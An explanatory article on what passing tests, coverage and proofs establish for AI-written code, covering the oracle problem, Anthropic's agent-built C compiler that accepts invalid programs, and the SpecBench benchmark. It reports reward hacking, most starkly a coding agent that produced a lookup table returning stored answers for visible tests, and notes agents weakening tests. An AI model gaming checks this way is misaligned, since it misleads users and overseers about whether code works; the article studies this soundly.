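# Testing and verifying AI-generated code: what passing tests, coverage, property-based testing and formal proof establish

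## What a passed test says about a program

Software testing means running a program on chosen inputs and checking what it does. It is the usual way to find out whether code works. AI coding agents, which are language models that can edit files and run commands, now also use test results to decide when they have finished. A person describes a feature, and the agent writes the code, runs the tests and revises the code until they all pass. The person then receives the program and is told that every test passed. How much this shows about the program depends on which inputs the tests tried and how the right answers were determined.

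### A leap-year function

Take a function that decides whether a year is a leap year. Here is a first attempt in Python:

```
def is_leap(year):
    return year % 4 == 0
```

The percent sign gives the remainder after a division, so the function returns true whenever the year is divisible by 4. If its author tests it on three years, it correctly returns false for 2022 and 2023 and true for 2024.

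The function is still wrong. In the Gregorian calendar, a year divisible by 100 is a leap year only if it is also divisible by 400. So 2000 was a leap year and 1900 was not, but the function returns "true" for both. It is wrong for exactly 3 years in every 400, and the next three are 2100, 2200 and 2300. It is correct for every year from 1901 to 2099, so someone testing familiar dates could try all 199 of those years and see every test pass.

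Each check on a year is a *test*, which consists of an input and a way to decide whether the outcome is acceptable, called the *test oracle*. Here the oracle is an expected value that the author wrote down, such as "false" for 2023, but it can also be a rule, another program or a person looking at the screen. A fixed set of tests is a test suite. The *specification* states what the program must and must not do, which for this function is the sentence about centuries. A program that passes its tests but violates its specification is a *false pass*, and the three-year suite produces one.

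A *negative case* is an input or action that the program must reject, or an effect that it must not have. If the specification restricts the function to whole numbers, 2023.5 should cause an error. The function above instead returns "false", as if 2023.5 were an ordinary year, and a test suite that contains only valid years will never detect this.

*Hidden behaviour* is a wider category that includes anything the program does that no test observes, such as its result for 1900, a file it deletes along the way, or the time it takes. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a 2015 survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues, lists database contents, execution time, power consumption and even heat among the things a tester could observe. Most tests check only the returned value, but sometimes other behaviour matters too. *Can chatbots craft correct code?*, an essay from the software security firm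 Trail of Bits, gives the example of cryptographic code, which has to take the same time on every input because an attacker can use timing differences to work out passwords. Two versions of such code could return the same answers on every input and pass the same tests, even though only one of them is safe to use.

### The agent's loop

Anthropic's *Best practices*, a guide to its coding agent Claude Code, describes a loop in which Claude does the work, runs a check, reads the result and repeats until the check passes. The check can be any signal Claude can read, such as a test suite, a build that succeeds or fails, or a screenshot to compare with a design. Users can also add a script that stops the agent from ending its turn while the check fails, but Claude Code overrides the script after it has blocked the agent eight times in a row, so a run can still end with the check failing.

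OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* (2025) says the company trained codex-1 on real programming tasks using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. Codex-1 was the model behind OpenAI's cloud coding agent at launch. One aim of the training was a model that can "iteratively run tests until it receives a passing result". The announcement also says that users still have to review all the agent's code by hand before they use it.

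The loop is useful because without it a person has to find every mistake. But the agent can only work towards passing the checks it has. Trail of Bits describes a developer who ran Vendetect, the firm's tool for finding copied code, and saw it crash. Claude traced the crash to a recursive function (one that calls itself), rewrote the function and submitted the change. The crash was gone, but Vendetect's output was now empty. The real cause was that two of the developer's files had names that differed only in capitalization, which macOS ignores by default. The rewrite would pass a check for crashes alone, but Vendetect's existing unit tests, which exercise small pieces of the program separately, failed on the new code when the reviewer ran them.

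*Visible tests* are tests that the author can run while writing the code. *Held-out tests* are tests that someone keeps back and runs only on the finished program. If an agent has the checks for 2022, 2023 and 2024 in its working folder, they are visible. A reviewer who privately tries 1900 afterwards is using a held-out test.

Passing a test is weaker evidence that a program is correct when the author has worked towards passing it, because a loop that ends only when the visible tests pass will produce a passing program whether or not the program is right. Suppose a correct program always passes a certain test, and a wrong one passes with probability *q*. Then a pass multiplies the odds that the program is correct by 1/*q*. If one wrong program in five passes a held-out test, a pass makes the odds five times better. For a visible test inside a loop that runs until it succeeds, *q* is close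 to 1, so the final pass barely changes the odds that code from that loop is correct.

Revising a program against visible tests removes mistakes, so the final version is probably better than the first draft. Passing a visible test shows that the program met that check on that input, but it is weak evidence that the program works on all other inputs.

Anthropic's *Give Claude a feedback loop* advises engineers to turn a bug report into a test before the fix, confirm that the test fails, and then block the agent from editing it. According to the page, such a test "is proof the bug is gone", but a pass proves only that the program is right about the inputs tested. Suppose somebody reports that a leap-year function returns "true" for 1900. The engineer writes a test that expects "false" for 1900, and it fails, as it should. The agent then adds a line that returns "false" when the year is 1900.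 The test now passes, but the function is still wrong about 2100. Locking the test file is still sensible, because an agent could otherwise weaken the test instead of repairing the code.

A held-out test is no longer hidden once the agent has revised its code in response to a failure on that test. Anthropic recommends a review by a fresh copy of the model, which sees the change and the criteria but not the reasoning behind the change. It adds that an independent check matters more the longer the agent has worked unattended. This should help with assumptions the first session picked up, but it may help less with a mistaken belief that both copies hold. *The Specification Spectrum*, an essay on how much of a programmer's intent a model has to guess, describes a similar problem between a developer and a model. If both forget an edge case, such as a number too large for its storage, the unit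 test passes even though the code is broken.

### Too many inputs to try

A larger suite could settle the matter for leap years, or nearly. A computer can run the function on every year from 1 to 10,000 in a moment. Even a function that takes any 32-bit integer, a whole number stored in 32 binary digits, has only 2³² possible inputs, or about 4.3 billion. At a billion tests a second that is a little over four seconds' work. Give the function a second 32-bit integer and the sum changes:

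2³² × 2³² = 2⁶⁴ ≈ 1.84 × 10¹⁹ combinations

1.84 × 10¹⁹ ÷ 10⁹ tests a second ≈ 1.84 × 10¹⁰ seconds ≈ 585 years

Checking even the addition of two numbers takes that much work. Programs that read a document or a web page have far more possible inputs.

In *Notes on Structured Programming*, the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra (1970) made a similar calculation about a machine at his university in Eindhoven that multiplied pairs of 27-bit integers. There are 2⁵⁴ such multiplications, and at some tens of microseconds each, trying them all would take more than 10,000 years. The machine would perform practically none of them in its working life, but its users needed every one to be right because they could not know in advance which ones they would ask for. Testing a sample of feasible size might miss whole classes of critical cases. Dijkstra concluded that testing can serve "to show the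 presence of bugs, but never to show their absence", a remark programmers have repeated ever since. He dated the notes August 1969 and made the same remark in a paper from that month, *Structured programming*. Buxton and Randell (1970) included the paper in *Software Engineering Techniques*, their report on a NATO conference held in Rome that October.

Taken literally, Dijkstra's remark is too strong. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, a newsletter essay, points out that when a function has finitely many inputs, testing every one proves it correct, and that even a partial suite rules out bugs on the inputs it tests. Dijkstra's argument depends on there being too many inputs to test them all. It also depends on a condition that the famous sentence omits, that the tester treats the program as a black box and looks only at its inputs and outputs.

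The leap-year function shows how much that condition matters. Reading its single line is enough to see that the result depends only on the remainder after division by 4. The true rule depends only on the remainder after division by 400, so tests on any 400 consecutive years establish whether the function is correct for every year. Without reading the code, the same 400 tests would establish much less, since a function could contain a special case for the year 5000. In *Concern for Correctness as a Guiding Principle for Program Composition*, Dijkstra (1970) recommended studying a program's internal structure until it is clear that if certain cases work, all the others must, then testing those cases and relying on reasoning for the rest. He conceded that this often required too much reasoning.

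Size also lowers the chance that a program is correct. If a program has *N* components and each is correct with probability *p*, Dijkstra put the chance that the whole program is correct at roughly *p* to the power *N*. With 1,000 components, each 99.9% likely to be right, the chance is about 37%. Programmers usually respond by measuring how much of the code the tests execute, generating many more inputs automatically, or proving the program correct.

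### Who knows the right answer?

Running the leap-year function on 10,000 years takes almost no time, but somebody still has to supply 10,000 right answers. A second function containing the full rule could supply them, but that function is the program the author wanted in the first place. If the author believes that every fourth year is a leap year, the second function will probably contain the same mistake. The author might even write a test that expects "true" for 1900. With that one wrong expected value, the faulty function would pass and a correct one would fail. *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* calls the first error a "miss", when the tester believes a wrong program has passed, and the second a "false alarm", when the tester believes a sound program has failed.

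The *oracle problem* is the difficulty of telling right behaviour from wrong for a given input. According to Barr and colleagues, the term "test oracle" goes back to a 1978 paper by William Howden. They define an oracle as a partial function from what happened in a test to true or false, so for some behaviour it gives no verdict. They compare a real oracle, *D*, with an imaginary one, *G*, that always gives the right answer. *D* is sound if everything it accepts is correct, or D(a) ⇒ G(a) for any behaviour *a*. An unsound oracle therefore accepts some incorrect behaviour. *D* is complete if it accepts everything that is correct, or G(a) ⇒ D(a). An incomplete oracle raises false alarms if it rejects correct behaviour. Nobody can know *G* except in the most trivial cases, so there is usually no way to check whether an oracle is sound or complete.

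In practice people make do with substitutes. Barr and colleagues collected 694 publications from 1978 to 2012 and sorted them by the kind of oracle involved. In 317, the oracle came from a formal specification, and in 245 from some other source, such as an earlier version of the program. Another 76 dealt with oracles that recognise only obvious faults, such as crashes. The remaining 56 were about how to cope without an automatic oracle, which generally means that a person inspects the results. These proportions describe research rather than daily work. In most industrial testing, according to the survey, the tester has no formal specification and has to check the program's behaviour by hand.

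Some inputs have no correct output until someone chooses one. For example, 1500 was a leap year under the Julian calendar, which Europe used before the Gregorian calendar began in 1582, but not if we extend the Gregorian rule backwards. Whether a function should return "true" for 1500 depends on its purpose, which a request for "a function that detects leap years" doesn't specify.

A Trail of Bits essay found the same gap in an even smaller program, a C function that adds 1 to an integer. Three models, since superseded (Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2), all translated it into the same obvious line of Python. The two versions agree until the result exceeds the largest number a C integer can hold. Beyond that point, C does not define what happens, while Python returns a bigger number. The translation is acceptable under the rules of C, which permit any result there. But if other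 parts of the original program relied on a particular compiler that wrapped round to a different value, the translation breaks them. Only the developer who wrote the C code could say whether the program relied on that behaviour, and that developer may never have considered the question.

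## Claude's C compiler and the programs it should have rejected

A compiler translates source code into machine code that a processor can run. It also has to report code that breaks the rules of the language. In February 2026 Anthropic released a C compiler that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had written, using test results as its main guide. The compiler can translate the core of an operating system, but it also translates many programs that it should reject.

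### Sixteen agents in a loop

In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic describes how he had sixteen copies of Claude work on a shared codebase. He wanted them to write a C compiler from scratch in Rust that was compatible with GCC (the GNU Compiler Collection, a free compiler in development since 1987) and could compile the Linux kernel. A short script started a new Claude session whenever the previous one ended. Each agent claimed a task by writing a small text file, did the work, merged its changes with the others' and deleted the file. No agent was in charge, and each usually picked whatever problem seemed most obvious to work on next. The project took two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, and cost just under $20,000 in usage fees.

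Carlini put most of his effort into the tests and the feedback around the agents. He writes that the check on the agents' work must be "nearly perfect, otherwise Claude will solve the wrong problem". He looked for good compiler test suites, wrote build scripts for open-source software, and designed new tests when he saw the agents repeating a mistake. Late in the project, new features kept breaking old ones, so he added stricter checks on each change. Once the compiler passed 99% of the test suite, each agent tried to get a different open-source program, such as the database SQLite, to compile.

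This division of labour failed on the Linux kernel because compiling it is one huge task. All sixteen agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini then used GCC as a test oracle. A new script compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with Claude's compiler. If the resulting kernel didn't work, the fault lay somewhere in the files compiled with Claude's compiler, and recompiling some of those with GCC narrowed it down.

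According to Carlini, the finished compiler can build a bootable Linux 6.9 for three processor families. It also compiles PostgreSQL, Redis and FFmpeg, and it can compile and run the game Doom. He also reports that it calls GCC for a piece of 16-bit startup code, fails on some projects and produces slow machine code.

Published accounts disagree about the compiler's size. Carlini gives it as 100,000 lines. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that compares coding agents' results on visible and held-out tests, gives 186,000. Derek Jones, who has written commercial compiler front ends and a sentence-by-sentence analysis of the C Standard, reviewed the code in *Investigating an LLM generated C compiler*, on his blog Shape of Code. He writes "106K", but this is probably a slip, because he also counts 351 files averaging 531 lines each, or about 186,000 lines in total.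 Carlini's lower figure may be an earlier or rougher count.

Carlini also reports that the compiler passes 99% of GCC's "torture" tests, while Zhao and colleagues say it passes all of them. The two accounts also differ on supervision, which matters more because Zhao and colleagues argue from this case that careful human guidance doesn't prevent the failures they study. They describe "continuous human supervision", whereas Carlini describes agents working "without active human intervention". In Carlini's first-hand account, a person wrote tests, watched the results and left the coding to the agents. If his account is right, the compiler is poor evidence about software that people guide closely.

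### What the torture suite contains

GCC's *C Language Testsuites* describes the several directories where GCC's developers keep their C tests. The torture suite, gcc.c-torture, holds code fragments that have "historically broken easily". One of its main directories contains programs that should compile, and another contains programs that should also link and run. GCC's developers run these tests at several optimization settings, because some bugs appear only when the compiler tries to make the code faster. They also switch off all warnings.

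Programs that must *not* compile are in a different directory, gcc.dg/noncompile. Other tests in gcc.dg compare the compiler's error messages and warnings with the expected text. Zhao and colleagues are therefore wrong about GCC when they call error detection "a dimension that standard compiler test suites omit", although the part of the suite that Carlini names does omit it.

A compiler that never checks for errors of this kind and translates whatever it can could still pass every test in those two torture directories, because all the source code in them is valid. Adding a correct check would not raise its score, and adding a slightly wrong one that sometimes rejects valid code would lower it. An agent trying to raise its torture score therefore has no incentive to write checks, and it takes a small risk each time it writes one.

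Compiling the larger programs, SQLite, Redis and the Linux kernel, also could not show whether the compiler rejects invalid code, because other compilers already accept all three. Similarly, testing the leap-year function on any number of valid years would not show what it does with 2023.5. GCC could have served as an oracle for invalid programs as well, but Carlini's script gave it only kernel files.

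### Sixty-one invalid programs

Zhao and colleagues tested Claude's finished compiler on the C compiler task in their benchmark. The task has 46 tests of single features, such as pointers or function calls, which the agents in their other experiments can see while they work. The compiler passed 45 of these (97.8%). It also passed 83.3% of the 299 held-out tests, of which 88 combine several features in one valid program, 150 come from the torture suite, and 61 are invalid programs that a compiler should reject.

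Claude's C compiler passed 83.3% of 299 tests, or 249, and failed 50. Zhao and colleagues attribute almost all the failures to invalid programs, and report a pass rate of over 97% on combinations of features in valid code. If that rate holds for all 238 valid programs, they account for at most 7 of the failures. At least 43 of the 61 invalid programs then failed, so the compiler accepted between 70% and 82% of the programs it should have rejected.

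Here are three that it accepted. A C program starts at the function called main, and in the first example "add" is a function with two parameters:

```
int main() { return add(1, 2, 3); }

int main() { int x = 1; int x = 2; return x; }

int main() { break; return 0; }
```

The first program passes three numbers to a function that takes two. On a 64-bit PC, the first few whole-number arguments are passed in registers, small storage slots in the processor, so the function would probably never read the third number, and the program would return 3 and appear to work. But the programmer has either passed one number too many or left out a parameter, and in the second case the sum is wrong. A compiler can readily detect the mismatch because it has both the call and the function's definition.

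The second program declares the variable x twice in the same scope. The programmer may have meant to change x from 1 to 2, or to give the second variable another name. Compiling the program to return either value would be a guess, so the only correct result is an error message. The third program uses "break", which jumps out of a loop or a switch statement, outside both. The C language gives this no meaning, so there is no basis for any machine code the compiler produces for it.

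All three programs break rules that the C Standard lists under the heading "Constraints". When a program breaks one of these rules, the standard requires the compiler to issue a *diagnostic*, which is a message of some kind, and a warning can be enough. Zhao and colleagues count a program as a failure if GCC rejects it and Claude's compiler doesn't, so a compiler that only warned could meet the standard and still fail their test. Claude's compiler accepted these programs without any message, so it failed by both measures.

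The 83.3% pass rate depends heavily on which tests are included. Without the 61 invalid programs, it would be about 97%, nearly the same as on the 46 simple tests. The 150 torture programs come from the suite that Carlini's agents had worked on, so they were hardly held-out tests for this compiler. Without them, the pass rate on the remaining 149 tests is between 66% and 71%. The number of invalid programs the compiler accepted is better evidence than any of these percentages.

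Zhao and colleagues call the difference of 14.5 percentage points between the two scores a "reward hacking gap", where reward hacking means raising the score on visible tests without meeting the specification. Agents that they ran on the same task had a median gap of 55 points. The label fits this compiler loosely, because Carlini's agents never worked on the benchmark's 46 visible tests.

*Evaluating Claude's C Compiler Against GCC*, a blog post, reports a similar result from a smaller experiment that tried six broken programs on both compilers. GCC reported a problem with all six, though it gave only a warning for two. Claude's compiler caught a missing semicolon and an undeclared variable. It silently accepted text stored in an integer variable, a function without a return type, a global variable defined twice and, again, a call that passed three arguments to a function with two parameters.

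Both errors that the compiler caught interfere with translation. A compiler has trouble parsing the rest of a program when it can't tell where a statement ends, and it can't fetch the value of a variable that has no place in memory. It can still translate a function call with an extra argument, so it will miss that error unless somebody has written a check for it.

### Why the checks are missing

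Jones found the same weakness with different programs. He gave the compiler examples from his book, many of which use rare features of C. It handled complex numbers, unusual characters in names and awkward rules about where a name is valid, but it wrongly accepted arithmetic on structures (bundles of several variables) and repeated declarations of the same name. A file accompanying the compiler's parser includes the words "No type checking during parsing", though Jones suggests that "no type checking" would be more accurate.

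The blog post with the six broken programs also includes a test of a C feature that picks a different result depending on whether a value is an integer, a fraction or a piece of text, and the compiler picked correctly. So it does work out the types of values, but it often doesn't check them against the rules about which types may go together.

Jones (2026) blames the training data for the compiler's failure to reject invalid programs. In *An LLM generated C compiler*, a message to a system safety mailing list, Jones writes that most public C code contains no semantic errors, which are violations of the language's rules about meaning in code that is otherwise well formed. People publish code after it compiles, so a model's training data contains a vast number of valid programs and few of the invalid ones that a compiler must flag. Zhao and colleagues instead blame the structure of the test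 suite, and say that neither the model's ability nor human oversight was the cause.

Training data can't be the whole explanation, and Jones himself supplied some of the evidence against it. For *C compiler conformance testing*, a 2024 post on Shape of Code, he gave ChatGPT 4o the text of 31 Constraint clauses and asked for short programs that break them. It wrote 242, and he spotted none that was wrong. If a much older model could turn the rules into invalid programs, Claude Opus 4.6 very likely knew that a function with two parameters shouldn't receive three arguments. It had probably also seen how other compilers check for this. In *The Claude C Compiler* (2026), Chris Lattner, who built the C compiler Clang, examined the code and concluded that the model's training data clearly includes the source code of GCC and of LLVM, the compiler project that includes Clang.

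But the test suite doesn't fully explain which errors the compiler catches either. C's `_Static_assert` stops compilation when a condition is false. The blog post describes a test with a false condition, and Claude's compiler correctly rejected the program. A suite of valid programs gives an agent no more reason to reject a false assertion than to reject a call with the wrong number of arguments. The agents seem to have implemented the assertion check because `_Static_assert` is a named feature of the language and its absence would be obvious, while checks on ordinary function calls are much easier to forget.

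Both explanations probably apply. Training on valid code may make a model less likely to write the checks, and a suite of valid programs doesn't reveal that they're missing. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to rerun the same agents with invalid programs among their tests. Zhao and colleagues tested only the finished compiler, so they can't rule out a limit in the model.

### Valid programs that go wrong

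Lattner considers the compiler a milestone, roughly what a strong team of undergraduates might build early in a project. His main criticism is that several of its design choices look aimed at passing tests, where a human would have built something more general. He expects that the compiler "won't be able to generalize well beyond its test-suite", and thinks the project's reported bugs confirm this.

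One of the first bugs on that list supports him. Within hours of the release, a user reported that the compiler couldn't compile "Hello world", the traditional first program and the example in its instructions. On fresh installations of two common versions of Linux, it didn't look in the right folders for two standard files. The blogger who tried the six broken programs didn't have this problem on a different machine, so the fault depended on how the machine was set up.

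Computer scientist John Regehr's research group makes Csmith and YARPGen, which generate random C programs for testing compilers. YARPGen works out in advance what each program should print, while Csmith's users compare the results from two compilers. A user had reported that Claude's compiler mistranslated 14 of 101 Csmith programs and 5 of 101 YARPGen programs. The compiler therefore still had many bugs on valid code, despite scoring 99% on the torture tests. One bug made it treat large unsigned numbers as if they fitted into a signed integer of the same size, so it could divide them wrongly.

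Regehr (2026) reduced each failing program to a few lines, gave it to OpenAI's Codex, and asked it to fix the bug and add a test. After 11 fixes, about 200,000 programs from each tool revealed no more mistranslations. He had thought the compiler might be hopelessly specialized for the tests used to develop it, in which case 11 fixes would not have been enough. This result counts against the more pessimistic reading of Lattner's criticism. It also suggests that an agent can fix this compiler quickly once it has a failing test, which is a reason to think negative tests would have helped.

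Regehr's tools compare the behavior of compiled programs, so they need valid programs as input. The repaired compiler could therefore pass all 400,000 tests and still accept an invalid program, such as one with a `break` outside a loop.

Some of the compiler's faults don't affect a program's output. In *CCC vs GCC* (2026), a blogger built SQLite with each compiler and ran the same 42 database operations on both versions. Both gave the same answers, but the version built with GCC, with optimization switched off, took 10.3 seconds, while the one built with Claude's compiler took two hours and six minutes, or 737 times as long. Gnanasekaran found a much smaller gap in *Benchmarking Claude C Compiler*, using a simulator of a simple computer. The code from Claude's compiler ran 12% faster than GCC's unoptimized code and took 2.76 times as long as GCC's optimized code.

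Nearly all of the two hours went on a single query for the rows in one table whose value doesn't appear in another. It took 7,432 seconds, about 158,000 times as long as the 0.047 seconds GCC's version took. The blogger's explanation accounts for a factor of at most about 12. It says that Claude's compiler keeps moving values in and out of memory, which makes each step about four times slower, and that poor use of the processor's cache slows it by another factor of two or three. The blogger adds that these penalties compound over a billion steps, but if every step takes 12 times as long, the whole query also takes 12 times as long, however many steps there are.

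GCC's version can't have taken a billion steps anyway:

10⁹ steps ÷ 0.047 seconds ≈ 21 billion steps a second

That is several steps per clock cycle on an ordinary processor, and each step would need many instructions. The two versions of SQLite must have found the same answer in different ways. One possible cause is that the compiler mistranslated part of the code that chooses how to run a query, which would be a real compiler bug that comparing answers could not reveal.

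The compiler contains code for a standard optimization that computes a repeated expression once and reuses the result. When Jones looked at the machine code for a few small examples, the optimization hadn't happened. The programs did some unnecessary work, which was hidden because they still gave the right results.

### A demonstration, and the price of more tests

Carlini presents the project as a test of what language models can barely do, and he says the compiler can't yet replace a real one. Earlier Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler, and Opus 4.5 produced one that couldn't handle any large real project. For such a test, the missing error checks matter little. Other compilers have already checked the code of Linux and SQLite many times, so people who want to build those projects lose little if this one doesn't check it again.

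The blogger who timed SQLite also tried to build Linux 6.9 with Claude's compiler. All 2,844 C files compiled without an error, but the build failed with 40,784 errors at the linking stage, which joins the compiled files into one program. Carlini had warned that the compiler's own assembler and linker were still buggy, and he used GCC's for his demonstration video, which may explain why his result was different.

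New C code contains mistakes that no compiler has caught yet, so missing checks matter much more to anyone writing it, including a coding agent that treats a successful build as a sign that its work is sound. With this compiler, the build would succeed even if the agent changed a function's parameters without updating the calls.

Negative tests for such mistakes would have taken little effort. Jones counted 80 Constraint clauses in a 2024 draft of the C Standard and estimated that they contain over 300 separate requirements, each of which needs at least one test. Someone who knows the standard very well might write a test in ten minutes, or 300 tests in 50 hours. Someone who knows it slightly less well might need an hour for each, or more than 40 working days for all of them. ChatGPT 4o did part of this work for Jones, though it sometimes skipped a requirement unless he gave it the relevant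 sentence on its own. His review of Claude's compiler points to a free collection of tests for the 80 clauses, along with the prompts that produced them. Anyone could add these tests to the compiler's test suite.

GCC's own invalid programs were also available, in the same collection of tests as the torture suite. Another compiler will word its error messages differently, so a script that reused these programs would have to accept any suitable error message. It would also need valid programs, because a compiler that rejected everything would pass every negative test. A program that calls `add(1, 2, 3)` is best paired with the same program calling `add(1, 2)`, which has to compile and return 3.

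## SpecBench: features that work alone and fail together

Claude's C compiler did well on valid programs that use several features of C at once. Other coding agents usually did much worse on the same task in SpecBench, a benchmark that Zhao and colleagues at Weco AI published in May 2026. The agents' compilers passed nearly all the tests of single features but failed many of the tests that combined features.

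For example, suppose a small calendar library has one function that checks whether a year is a leap year and another that adds days to a date. The leap-year function correctly returns "false" for 1900, but the date function contains its own outdated copy of the rule, which treats every fourth year as a leap year. One test checks the leap-year function on 1900, and another checks that the day after 28 February 2023 is 1 March. Both pass, but the library gives the day after 28 February 1900 as 29 February, even though 1900 was not a leap year.

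### One specification, two test suites

SpecBench reports 30 tasks, although its task list has 31 entries. In each, an agent must build a whole program in C, Python or Go, from a JSON parser up to an operating-system kernel. The agent gets a written specification, starter code with unfinished functions, and an average of 59 visible tests, which check one feature at a time. It never sees the held-out tests, which average 93 per task and mostly combine the same features as a user might. Every task also has a reference program that passes both sets of tests. These programs range from about 1,500 lines to about 110,000.

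The benchmark's main measure is the difference between two pass rates:

gap = share of visible tests passed − share of held-out tests passed

A program that passes 90% of the visible tests and 60% of the held-out ones has a gap of 30 percentage points. Zhao and colleagues argue that the held-out tests add no requirements to the specification, so a program that meets the specification should pass both suites and have a gap of zero. The gap means little without the held-out score, because a program that fails every test also has a gap of zero. Some of the C compilers that agents wrote for the benchmark had no gap because they didn't work at all.

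Zhao and colleagues ran three coding agents. OpenAI's Codex used GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Code used Claude Opus 4.6, and the open-source OpenCode used several models from DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax. All these models date from late 2025 or early 2026, and the leading companies have since released much stronger ones.

An outer loop around each agent saved versions of the program and selected which one the agent worked on next. The simplest loop, Linear, always continues from the latest version and returns the last one. Autoresearch also refines one program step by step, but keeps the version with the best score on the visible tests. AIDE, which three of the benchmark's four authors helped create, builds a tree of versions and extends the most promising one. In AIDE and Autoresearch, the visible tests therefore both guide the agent's edits and determine which version is kept.

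### Program size, stronger models and longer searches

Visible scores were close to 100% in most combinations of agent and loop, while held-out scores varied widely. Claude Code's held-out scores were roughly 43 to 48 points below its visible scores with each of the three loops, so anyone who saw only the visible results would have greatly overrated its programs.

Larger programs tended to have larger gaps. Zhao and colleagues found that the 90th percentile, the gap that only one run in ten exceeds, rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program. Their abstract gives 28 points and doesn't mention that the figure is the 90th percentile. The longest reference program is about 73 times as long as the shortest, so the fitted line rises by about 50 points over the whole range. The worst gap was 21 points on tasks with fewer than 10,000 lines and 100 points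 on tasks with more than 25,000 lines, where a program passed every visible test and no held-out test.

The fit is loose, with an R² of 0.21, so program length accounts for only about a fifth of the variation. Zhao and colleagues explain the trend by the number of ways in which features can interact. Ten features form 45 pairs, and a hundred features form 4,950, so a suite that tests features one at a time leaves out more and more as a program grows. In SpecBench, though, the visible suites hardly grow at all. The last column of this table divides the average number of visible tests by the average length of the reference program:

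| Lines in reference program | Tasks | Average lines | Average visible tests | Visible tests per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10,000 | 9 | 5,100 | 53 | 10.4 |
| 10,000 to 25,000 | 13 | 13,800 | 66 | 4.8 |
| Over 25,000 | 8 | 45,600 | 54 | 1.2 |

The operating-system kernel has 36 visible tests for 110,000 lines. A large program in SpecBench therefore has far fewer tests per line as well as more interactions between features, and we can't tell from the trend how much each of these matters.

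Time may matter too. Each step of an agent's work had a limit of 10 minutes, or 20 for compilers, and a whole tree search typically took two to four hours, which is very little time to write an operating-system kernel. An agent could write enough code to pass 36 tests and run out of time before writing the rest.

Stronger models had smaller gaps, though even the strongest had one. Zhao and colleagues ranked the models by their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in academic subjects and a crude measure of programming ability. Weaker models scored almost as high as stronger ones on the visible tests but lower on the held-out tests. A team that switched to a cheaper model could therefore still see all its tests pass but receive a worse program.

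Longer searches did not reliably close the gap. The typical gap stayed above zero throughout, and the worst gaps often grew. One reason is that once a program passes all the visible tests, the agent has no failure to respond to. For example, in one part of an experiment in *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* (2026), the first program from DeepSeek-V4-Flash passed every visible test in all 55 cases, so the model made no revisions. Five of those programs failed hidden tests, and allowing more revisions would not have changed them.

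Still, a program can improve while the gap between its visible and held-out scores grows. If its visible score rises from 60% to 95% and its held-out score rises from 40% to 55%, the gap doubles from 20 to 40 points. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, on 26 long engineering tasks. All six models tested at different time limits scored higher on hidden cases when they had more time. Across fourteen models, however, visible scores were on average 18 points higher than hidden scores. The tasks differ too much from SpecBench's to compare the sizes of the gaps, but newer models clearly still have them.

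### The database that could not combine its commands

One agent's SQL database passed all its visible tests but only 35% of the held-out ones. SQL is a language for querying data stored in tables. The agent had written a separate handler (a piece of code) for each main command. SELECT picks columns, JOIN matches rows from two tables, GROUP BY groups rows that share a value, and HAVING filters the resulting groups. Each handler worked when a test used its command alone.

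The program failed when a query joined employees to departments, grouped them by a column from the join and then filtered the groups. Here is a query of that kind:

```
SELECT d.name, COUNT(*)
FROM employees e
JOIN departments d ON e.dept_id = d.id
GROUP BY d.name
HAVING COUNT(*) > 1;
```

It asks which departments have more than one employee. If Ana and Ben work in Sales and Cleo works in Legal, the right answer is a single row with "Sales" and 2. The handlers can only produce it if they share several pieces of information:

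1. JOIN creates rows with columns from both tables, so the later handlers need the new list of columns.
2. The letters e and d are aliases, or short names for the tables, and GROUP BY has to know that d stands for departments.
3. If both tables have a column called "name", every handler needs the same method of working out which one the query means.
4. GROUP BY forms the groups, and HAVING needs the count for each group to decide which ones to keep.

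The agent's program kept no shared record of this. According to Zhao and colleagues, its GROUP BY code could not find columns that came from a join.

A similar program could fail less visibly. Suppose its GROUP BY handler looks for columns only in the employees table and ignores the letter d. It finds a "name" column there and makes three groups, for Ana, Ben and Cleo, with one row each. HAVING then removes all three because none has more than one row. The user gets an empty table with no error message and may conclude that no department has two employees.

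A better design would pass one description of the current columns, aliases and groups from each step to the next. An agent working through single-feature tests has little reason to build this, because letting each handler look up its own columns is quicker. Adding the shared description later means rewriting handlers that already pass their tests.

On the C compiler task, Codex produced a 2,900-line table that recognized the visible test programs and returned stored answers. It scored 97% on the visible tests and 0% on the held-out ones. AIDE selected the table for its visible score and discarded a real compiler from the same run that had scored 53% on the visible tests and 43% on the held-out ones.

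Visible scores are usually a better guide than that. When Cole and colleagues picked the attempt with the highest visible score out of eight, it scored 6.4 points higher on hidden cases than a random attempt, about half the gain a perfect choice would have brought. On software tasks the share was only about a third, partly because 134 of the 896 software attempts passed every visible check but scored zero on the hidden workloads.

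### Adding combinations to the visible tests

If agents neglect combinations of features because no visible test includes them, adding such tests should help. Zhao and colleagues compared the original visible tests with two expanded suites, one that added tests combining features and another that added combinations about as difficult as those in the held-out suite. They left the held-out tests unchanged.

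The results varied widely between tasks. The gap on the SQL database fell from 35 points to 9 when the visible suite included combinations. (The failed database described above came from a worse run, with a gap of 65 points.) On the C compiler, the gap grew by 25 points, and on several other tasks it barely moved. Zhao and colleagues conclude that extra tests help when an agent can combine the features but has had no failing test to prompt it, and don't help when the combinations are too difficult for the agent. They suggest that the C compiler got worse because the larger suite imposed conflicting requirements on code whose parts depend heavily on one another.

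The SQL result fits this explanation, but it rests on only 11 held-out tests, each worth about 9 points. If the program passed all its visible tests before and after, the gap shrank from about four failed held-out tests to one.

The explanation for the C compiler is less convincing. The tests can't contradict one another if the reference compiler passes them all, though a change to the agent's code could make one test pass and another fail. But failing more of the visible tests would lower the visible score and narrow the gap. If the visible score was already close to 100%, as it was in most runs, the gap could grow by 25 points only if the held-out score fell by about that much. Difficulty might explain why the extra tests didn't help, but it doesn't explain why the compiler would get worse on programs the agent hadn't seen.

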